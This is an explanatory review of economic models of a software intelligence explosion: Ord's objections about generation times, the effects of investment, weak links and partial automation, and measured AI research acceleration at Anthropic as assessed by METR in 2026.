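Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they also ignore shortages of experimental compute and data in this calculation. Accounting for these shortages could reverse the result. With Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed stock of chips and a labour share of one third, the exponent is 1.40 ÷ 3 − 1.01, or −0.54, so the growth rate halves every 1.8 doublings instead of rising.

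Chan and colleagues accept that their r could be too high or too low for several other reasons. They also note that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the forecast. They claim only that the existing evidence is consistent with an explosion, which the calculation supports.

### Ord's objection to infinite growth

Ord argues that the usual equation makes infinite growth look easier to achieve than it is, first because of the equation's form. Under full automation, dA/dt is proportional to A raised to a constant power. If that power is above one, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. All faster-than-exponential growth in this model therefore leads to a singularity, but only because the equation uses a power of A. Other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth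 without one.

Ord gives a general test. If A rises at a speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. Suppose that f(A) is A × log(A), so that the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far. The tenth doubling then takes about a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as long. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. A still grows faster than exponentially, because its logarithm grows exponentially.

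This equation could be right if researchers learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Ord concedes that few equations give faster than exponential growth without reaching a singularity, and that duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of this range. This argument would be weak if it were his only one.

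Ord's second argument is much stronger. A better AI can't help with research until the laboratory has designed, trained and deployed it, and Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. In the usual equation, it is zero. If it is instead always three months, there are 40 generations in ten years, and each improves A by a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can improve A by a larger percentage than the last.

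A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. If generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years, but if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they don't fit into any finite period. When the times shrink fast enough, a singularity occurs even if each generation adds only a fixed amount to A. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends on how fast the generations become shorter, and hardly at all on how much each one achieves.

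Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some feedback loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that lets it use tools, take only seconds, but they improve a small part of the system and soon run out of gains. Better pre-training takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a related reason for a minimum generation time. A growing population of AI researchers could do the easily divided work first, but would eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments that must happen one after another.

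The next table shows how much a minimum generation time changes the earlier forecast with an r of 1.6 and a lambda of 0.6. In the second column, every improvement adds AI researchers immediately. In the other two, the laboratory updates its AI researchers only every three months or once a year.

| Years | Level of A, continuous updates | Level of A, updates every three months | Level of A, yearly updates |
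|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 370 | 110 | 28 |
| 4 | 12 million | 3,500 | 145 |
| 5 | infinite since year 4.1 | 9 million | 1,200 |

Growth accelerates in all three columns. Even with yearly updates, A rises 2.5-fold in the first year and 8.5-fold in the fifth, though it becomes infinite only with continuous updates. The delay makes little difference in the first year, but by the fourth, A is several thousand times higher with continuous updates than with updates every three months.

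### Forecasts with a minimum generation time

The times in the first forecast table, 1.8 and 4.1 years, are therefore best read as the latest points by which the equation must have stopped working. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, but the date still influences how people picture the forecast. Finite quantities are more useful to report, such as how much progress happens in the first year or how long the growth rate takes to rise tenfold.

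A forecaster also has to check whether the generations could be short enough. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, efficiency doubles every two weeks once growth is ten times as fast, but they say a leading training run can take three months or more, so efficiency would have to double more than six times during a single run. They suggest that laboratories could keep improving the same model after pre-training or shorten runs with more efficient training, but say it is unclear how far either method can go.

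Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model that allows for retraining. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training must take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If doubling the pace previously took five doublings of software, it now takes six. The headline probabilities change by no more than two percentage points.

This is a good answer to the objection that retraining slows progress, but only a partial answer to Ord, because in the model, training can always become shorter. Making progress ten times faster would require cutting a three-month training run to nine days, and making it a hundred times faster would require cutting the run to less than a day. Nine days seems achievable for a laboratory willing to give up some capability. It is harder to believe that a laboratory could design, train and test a better AI every day, though nobody has measured the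 shortest time this could take.

If generations have a minimum length, Ord thinks it plausible that growth would go through four phases. It starts out exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens the generations. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided that each generation improves A by a constant percentage. Finally, it levels off as efficiency nears its limit. An equation with an r above one might describe the accelerating phase well but be badly wrong about the phase that follows.

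Finding that r is above one over a limited period therefore cannot settle whether growth has a singularity, because that depends on the whole future relation between A and its rate of progress. Ord would still count an r above one as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at how r is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

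Monthly growth rates that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent wouldn't prove that a singularity is coming either, because growth can keep accelerating this way without ever becoming infinite.

The choice of measure can mislead in the other direction, by producing a singularity that means very little. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. That becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task, which is impressive but doesn't make it infinitely capable. Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness, because even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI good at work whose results nobody can reliably score. But laboratories can aim for smarter AI as well as cheaper copies, so Ord regards models based on efficiency as something of a lower bound.

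Automated research could be fast and dangerous even without an explosion. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, this would not be an explosion in any of these models, but AI would still progress as much each year as it previously did in a decade.

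## Adding investment and partial automation to the forecast

The forecasts so far kept the stock of chips fixed and had AI take over all the research on a single day. Real laboratories buy chips with the money their AI earns, and they automate research a few tasks at a time. Buying chips makes an acceleration more likely, but leaving some tasks to people slows it and can stop it.

### When better AI pays for more chips

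Better AI brings in revenue, which developers spend on compute to run more AI researchers, who improve the AI again. The forecast combines this feedback loop from the laboratory-equipment model with Jones's equation, in which ideas get harder to find, so the extra spending has to make up for that difficulty.

Whether it does so depends on how revenue responds. Suppose that one per cent more effective compute (chips times algorithmic efficiency) raises a laboratory's revenue by half a per cent, and that the laboratory spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips. If its algorithms become one per cent more efficient, revenue rises by half a per cent, and in time so does the stock of chips. The new chips add to effective compute, so revenue rises by another quarter of a per cent, then an eighth, and so on. In the end the laboratory has one per cent more chips and two per cent more AI researchers.

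On a fixed stock of chips, fully automated research accelerates only if r is above one. Here the number of AI researchers grows twice as fast as efficiency, so r only has to be above 0.5. In general the condition is

r > 1 − α

where α is the percentage rise in revenue from one per cent more effective compute. Trammell and Korinek's condition for an economy in which capital does the research has the same form.

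With an r of 0.8 and a lambda of 0.6, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 10 per cent if the number of chips is fixed. With the revenue loop and an α of one half, each doubling raises the growth rate by 37 per cent. In this second case, if efficiency tripled in the year before automation and chips arrive as soon as the laboratory can pay for them, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite two years after automation.

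Tadepalli holds compute fixed because it is unlikely to be part of the loop on the short timescales that worry people. Delays in delivering chips postpone the acceleration but don't change the threshold for r. The value of α is a more serious doubt, because one laboratory can raise its revenue by taking customers from another, which doesn't give the industry as a whole any more money for chips. If every laboratory doubles its effective compute at once, prices may fall, and α may be much lower than an estimate based on any single company's accounts.

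### Spending as the input in Davidson's framework

Davidson's 2023 framework includes this loop. In its full version, the *Takeoff speeds report*, he measures a training run by the number of calculations (FLOP) that it would have taken to train the same system with the algorithms of 2020:

2020-FLOP = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × software multiplier

The software multiplier is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. In Davidson's example, spending grows by 30 per cent a year and the other two factors by 40 per cent each. These continuous growth rates add up to 110 per cent a year, which is equivalent to tripling every year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

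The *effective FLOP gap* is how many times more 2020-FLOP it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20 per cent of them. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was 10,000. At the rates in the example, crossing that gap would take over eight years, but his median estimate was about three, because he expected spending to rise as the potential rewards became clearer and AI to do a growing share of the research. In his simulations, AI's contribution to the research makes the period about two and a half times shorter.

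The framework therefore calculates the growth rates of hardware and software from research spending, using semi-endogenous equations with diminishing returns, rather than fixing them in advance. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core constant-elasticity production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. AI labour contributes to each by taking over tasks, so the research input is spending plus the work AI can do.

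The main output is the time AI takes to go from being able to perform 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent. Davidson also reports economic measures, such as the time GDP growth takes to rise from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, but trusts them less because they need further assumptions about regulation, equipment and adoption. Even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold in his model if technology and physical capital stayed the same.

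Changing the research input in such a model requires changing r as well. For OpenAI, with efficiency tripling every year, r is about 0.85 if the input is compute spending and 1.3 if it is staff, because spending grew faster than staff. A forecaster who used 1.3 with spending would expect doubling the budget to eventually raise efficiency by a factor of 2.5, whereas 0.85 gives a factor of 1.8.

Some of the speed in Davidson's fastest scenarios also comes from laboratories expanding training quickly by using a larger fraction of the world's existing chips. Once they use most of those chips, training can grow further only as new ones are made.

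### GATE and the decision to invest

Davidson projects how much companies will spend instead of deriving it from what they stand to gain, which he considers a significant weakness. Epoch AI's *GATE* derives spending by imagining a planner who divides the world's output among consumption, chips and data centres, software and hardware research, and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the path that gives the highest total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

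Investment depends on expectations. If the planner foresees that AI will soon automate valuable work, building data centres now is worth the lost consumption. The resulting growth makes further investment affordable. GATE penalises building too fast, and users can limit hardware efficiency, so a high return doesn't immediately produce unlimited chips.

The planner must also divide compute between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones. Training larger models increases the share of tasks that AI can do, while running more copies adds digital workers to the tasks AI already does.

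GATE's research input is dollars spent on software and hardware research, with diminishing returns to both. It projects GDP, consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated over time. The default r of 1.25 for software was not estimated from research input measured in dollars, so applying it to dollar spending can understate software progress when input prices fall. Suppose research spending doubles while the price of compute and other inputs halves. Real research input then quadruples, which at an r of 1.25 eventually makes algorithms 5.7 times as efficient. Counting only the doubling in dollars would give 2.4 times.

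A planner who maximises everyone's consumption is an odd way to model half a dozen competing companies. Companies don't collect all the benefits of their research, so they may invest too little. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner undervalues research for that reason. Another setting makes the planner unsure how much compute automation requires, which should also moderate investment. But competition could increase investment if each company spends heavily to avoid losing customers to the others, and the planner's problem doesn't include this effect.

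GATE also leaves out non-AI productivity growth and data as an input to AI development. It is much more useful for showing how investment responds to a given set of assumptions than for judging which assumptions are right.

### Several kinds of research at once

AI could also do research outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) connects several research sectors in one model. Tadepalli describes the model's AI sector as one part of an economy-wide feedback loop, in which each sector's technology spills over to research in the others.

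In a network like this, growth explodes if an improvement is larger after passing through all the sectors and back than it was at the start, even if no single sector meets this condition alone.

Suppose AI does all software and hardware research, a laboratory's spending on chips is constant, and better hardware means more computing power for the same money. Improvements in either software or hardware then increase the number of AI researchers. Let r be 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware. If the number of AI researchers rises by 10 per cent, software eventually improves by about 7 per cent and hardware by about 5 per cent, so the number rises by a further 12 per cent. The next round adds 14 per cent. If only software improved, the initial 10 per cent rise would lead to further rises of about 7, 5 and 3.5 per cent, and the process would fade. In this simple case, the condition for the rises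 to keep getting larger is that the two values of r add up to more than one.

Better hardware also eases the shortage of experiments, because it adds computing power as well as researchers. In the earlier calculation for OpenAI, which gave experimental compute two thirds of the weight, a fixed stock of chips reduced the r for software from 0.96 to 0.32. The next table assumes an r of 5 for hardware, roughly what Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the density of transistors, but gives AI labour a weight of only one tenth in hardware research because factories and equipment matter so much there.

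| One per cent improvement in | Eventual gain in software | Eventual gain in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.32% | 0.5% |
| Hardware | 0.96% | 0.5% |

If software and hardware both improve by 1 per cent, software improves by 1.28 per cent and hardware by 1 per cent in the next round, then by 1.37 and 1.14 per cent in the round after that. Each later round is about 11 per cent larger than the last, so growth accelerates. Without the hardware loop, each round of software gains would be only a third as large as the one before.

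This result is fragile, because the rounds shrink if AI labour's weight in hardware research is below about 8 per cent instead of 10. An economy could also meet the condition and still accelerate slowly by the standards of software, because a round that includes designing a chip, building a production line and installing the product takes years. If higher output also funds more research, as it does in the 2026 paper, the condition becomes easier to meet, but that loop is slow too.

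### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

All of this assumes that AI can do every research task. Suppose instead that a project takes a team ten weeks, nine of them on work that AI can do and one on work that it can't. If AI does its part instantly, the project takes one week, so research is ten times as fast. Speeding up the AI further wouldn't shorten the project, but teaching it to do half of the remaining work would make research twenty times as fast as it was without AI.

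The example is stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, and people move to whatever tasks still need them. The greatest possible speedup of research effort, with unlimited AI labour, is

(1 ÷ human-only share of tasks)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a tenth of the tasks left for humans, the limit is 10 if σ is zero, as in the example, and 100 if σ is 0.5. With half the tasks left, it is 2 or 4. Early automation therefore brings modest gains and late automation enormous ones. Davidson's guesses in 2023 were modest for the early stage. He thought that automating 20 per cent of AI research tasks would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40 per cent by about 1.8.

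The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up substantially only after automation has removed the vast majority of these "weak links". For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones also calculates that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of GDP.

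### A slow explosion

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts weak links into a growth model and calibrates it to US history. In their account, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the replacement saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more. At 3 points, a task that switched to machines is about twice as productive after 23 years as it would have been with people.

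They estimate that if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have missed 87 per cent of its TFP growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. To find out which tasks firms automated in which year, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call heroic. The exact percentage depends on those answers, so it deserves less trust than the broader finding that most gains come from automating more tasks rather than from better machines on the same ones, which follows from the logic of weak links.

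To forecast growth, they add an idea production function in which machines gradually take over tasks. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least fifty years. But if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once automation reaches the last weak links.

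These are forecasts of GDP, so they conflict less with forecasts of AI progress than they seem to. GDP includes nursing, construction and many other kinds of work that an AI laboratory doesn't need. Algorithms could improve very fast for years while GDP growth barely changed. The forecasts conflict only if AI research has weak links of its own that last as long as those in the wider economy.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's paper as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds. In their model, a single stock of ideas makes people and machines more productive at every task. In reality, companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that slow everything else down. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves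 AI in particular.

Coey also questions whether data from the past forty years can determine the parameters. AI might help scientists combine earlier work, which would lower beta, or choose better projects, which would raise lambda. Small changes in either parameter matter. For example, if lambda is 0.6 and AI lowers beta from 0.75 to 0.6, r rises from 0.8 to 1. There is little evidence yet that AI has this effect, and Coey offers only anecdotes.

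Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI and who can do the same tasks as people. This would bring the investment loop into the model, but Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely on any task once the machines are productive enough. Calling some of those machines digital workers speeds up growth only if they can do the bottleneck tasks sooner, which is the point in dispute.

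*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor prompted by one of Jones's talks, disputes the timing. Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. This is a fair criticism of the dates but not of the mechanism, and the dates are unsettled anyway. The March 2026 draft warns that its numbers may change. Earlier that month, Coey quoted results from the paper in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

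### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Tadepalli's paper examines weak links inside AI research. It separates two kinds of improvement that Jones's equation combines. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do.

A forecast that counts "effective researchers" converts both into a single number, which hides the difference. The table applies Tadepalli's equation for research effort, with a σ of 0.5, to a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. On the tasks that AI can do, the laboratory's chips run AI equivalent to another 99,000 or 198,000 researchers. Simply counting effective researchers would give the laboratory 100 or 199 times its original research effort in every row.

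| Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort with 99,000 AI researchers | Research effort with 198,000 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 times the original | 4.0 times |
| 90% | 55 times | 71 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 198 times |

When AI can do half the tasks, doubling the number of AI researchers adds almost nothing, and the total number of researchers overstates research effort 25-fold or more. That number is nearly right when AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks. With 99,000 AI researchers, however, greater capability can never raise research effort above 100 times the original, because a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks. As ideas keep getting harder to find, progress then slows just as it does with a constant human staff.

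A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement, and Tadepalli derives a separate return for each. *Efficiency returns* are the number of times AI labour on a fixed stock of chips doubles when research input doubles. *Capability returns* are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in input. Both returns must be above one for an explosion, because the lower one determines the long-run outcome.

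Dividing the continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research labour, 0.86, gives the efficiency returns of 1.07 already reported. Measuring capability is harder because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

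Tadepalli converts the horizon into a share of tasks by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Subtracting the part of the trend that comes from larger training runs leaves 46 per cent. With a σ of 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

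That would be easily high enough, but the assumptions are strong. Taken at face value, the whole trend cuts the human-only share of research by a factor of more than twelve every year. If people still had to do half of the work today, they would have to do only 4 per cent of it a year from now. A model that completes a task half the time in a test may also be unable to take it over in a working laboratory. Tadepalli answers part of this objection by noting that the required success rate doesn't matter as long as the horizon grows equally fast at every rate, but this doesn't address work that is hard for reasons other than its length.

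The efficiency returns are above one in 56 per cent of the simulations and the capability returns in 85 per cent, but both are above one in only the 49 per cent reported earlier. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli concludes that the most useful thing to measure is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the growth of research labour would remove 11 per cent.

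Research labour ranks so low partly because the simulations consider only a narrow range for it, from roughly a doubling to a little more than a tripling each year. It is the denominator of both returns, and a wider range would change both a great deal:

| Assumed growth of past research labour | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent a year | 5.0 | 16 |
| Doubling every year | 1.3 | 4.3 |
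| 2.4-fold every year (Tadepalli's baseline) | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Tripling every year | 0.84 | 2.7 |

Besides the missing experimental compute, Tadepalli acknowledges that the efficiency and labour figures cover different periods. The model also does not fully separate quality from quantity. If AI becomes better than any human at choosing research directions, the model represents this only as an efficiency gain on that task, as if the laboratory had acquired more copies of an ordinary researcher.

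The model also keeps the stock of chips fixed, and letting the laboratory buy more would make both conditions easier to meet. Extra chips for running AI add researchers, so with the revenue response of one half used earlier, the efficiency returns would only have to exceed 0.5 instead of one. Extra chips for training would restore the 54 per cent of horizon growth that Tadepalli leaves out, so AI would learn new tasks about twice as fast. But if AI never learned to do one per cent of research, a constant human staff would limit research effort to 100 times its original level with a σ of zero, or 10,000 times with a σ of 0.5, no matter how many chips the laboratory bought.

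## Checking the forecast against measured acceleration

AI did a growing share of the research at leading laboratories in 2025 and 2026, so forecasters can begin to compare their models' predictions with what happened. Staff and compute also kept growing, which complicates the comparison. But growth at the old rates should only continue the old trend, so the models' predictions differ mainly in how much AI's extra labour should have added to that trend.

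The table shows how fast algorithmic efficiency should improve, relative to its pace before AI helped. Each year, staff doubles and compute grows 3.3-fold. Lambda is 0.6 except in Romer's model. In the middle column, AI doubles each researcher's output once. In the last column, AI multiplies each researcher's output by a factor that starts at one and doubles every year.

| What drives progress | AI doubles researchers' output once | AI's multiplier doubles every year |
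|---|---|---|
| Researchers, without diminishing returns (Romer) | Twice the pace, which was already doubling every year | Pace quadruples every year |
| Researchers, with diminishing returns (Jones) | 1.5 times, fading back to 1 | Rises towards 2 |
| Researchers with a weight of one third, compute with the rest | 1.15 times, fading back to 1 | Rises towards 1.2 |
| Compute or spending alone, including the linear laboratory-equipment model | 1 | 1 |

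There was evidence against Romer's model even before AI started to help, because laboratory staff had grown two- to threefold a year and the pace of progress had not doubled along with it. A speed-up without faster growth in compute or spending would count against the model in the bottom row. Jones's equation would be in doubt if researchers demonstrably got far more done but progress never sped up, or if a speed-up lasted long after AI's multiplier had stopped rising.

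### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must help researchers before progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

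They set r to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They set the last term to 6.5, which means that making algorithms one per cent more efficient raises the ECI by 0.065 points, and tripling their efficiency raises it by about seven. The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute does.

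There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. They get 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort per point. Each point must add enough research effort to produce the next one, which takes algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient and, if r is one, 15 per cent more research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the whole research effort at Anthropic, which develops both, 15 per cent more productive.

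Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, below the threshold of one.

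Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doubt several of its inputs. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and people's labour is only part of research effort. On the other hand, the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, for instance, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. Their model might also be wrong, and so might the 6.5 if algorithms improve most at large scale. The condition also leaves out revenue that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this loop, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

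The result also depends on which input series determines r. The table repeats the calculation for the same record of progress, in which efficiency triples every year.

| Assumed growth of past research input | r | Threshold per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9 per cent per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, 20 per cent a year | 6 | 2.6% | 3.4 |
| Labour, doubling every year | 1.6 | 9.6% | 0.90 |
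| All inputs, tripling every year | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Compute, 3.3-fold a year | 0.92 | 17% | 0.52 |

With an r of 1.6, the estimate of 9 per cent is too close to the threshold to show whether a self-sustaining acceleration is under way. A forecaster who believed that research labour had grown by only 20 per cent a year would conclude that one was well under way.

The last row overstates the loop's strength. If compute is the only input, making researchers four times as productive does not increase research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9 per cent per point. With an r of one, the loop's strength is then 0.19.

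### How a weak loop still speeds up progress

A loop below the threshold does not leave the pace of progress unchanged. Suppose its strength is one half, and staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. The capability that they add each year makes research more productive, which adds half as much capability again, then a quarter, and so on, so the pace settles at twice what it would be without the loop. With constant returns, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace by

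1 ÷ (1 − s)

Cunningham and colleagues' strength of 0.56 therefore implies an eventual speed-up of about 2.3 times, even though they conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The speed-up would be about tenfold with the strength of 0.90 in the table. In either case, progress would slow again if laboratories stopped adding staff and chips.

This makes a single measurement of the pace hard to interpret. A loop with a strength of one half ends at twice the old pace, but a loop above the threshold also passes through twice the old pace on its way up. Telling the two loops apart takes several measurements, because the pace levels off in the first case and keeps rising in the second.

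### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

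METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants, though The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon".

Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the trend. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

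Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

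Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which forecasters need to judge whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

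### Anthropic's own estimate of less than two

A few months earlier, Anthropic had said in its August Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because models had begun to score too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for further improvement to show. In late September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

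The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

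METR and Anthropic disagree less about the numbers than the headlines suggest, because they use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compares it with what its researchers would achieve today without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than two, as Anthropic said. That speed-up corresponds to a loop with a strength of 0.4, somewhat below Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

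### What the doubling implies about compute

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Growth of 4.5-fold a year is 2.2 doublings. Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year adds 1.6 doublings, for a total of 3.8 doublings of effective compute a year. If capability now improves twice as fast, effective compute must double about 7.5 times a year. If training compute still accounts for 2.2 of those doublings, the other 5.3 must come from better algorithms, more than three times as many as before.

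This is hard to reconcile with the linear laboratory-equipment model if compute is the input. In that model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to compute divided by efficiency. Efficiency must have risen at least threefold over the year, so research compute would have had to grow about tenfold for efficiency's growth rate to triple. The world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, though Anthropic's research compute may have grown much faster. METR's public finding also concerns training compute, not experiments. The observation is therefore strong evidence against a version of the model in which training compute alone drives progress, but weaker evidence against one in which experiments do.

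Alternatively, capability may not have improved this fast. More than five doublings a year amount to a 40-fold gain in efficiency, which is hard to believe. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

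### Self-reported productivity

To tell whether researchers or chips drove the speed-up, forecasters need to know how much more each researcher gets done with AI. If AI did cause 80 per cent of the doubling, then by the same arithmetic algorithmic progress is about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. If researchers are the only input and never duplicate each other's work, each must get at least 2.3 times as much done with AI. If labour has a weight of only one third, the figure rises to at least 12 times. Both figures are minimums because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster.

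Self-reports can support almost any number in this range. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The October model also came too late to contribute to most of the models in METR's data.

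Even the fourfold gain from the Mythos Preview survey is doubtful. On one interpretation, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in every hour without AI, including thinking, writing and meetings. The post calls that very unlikely.

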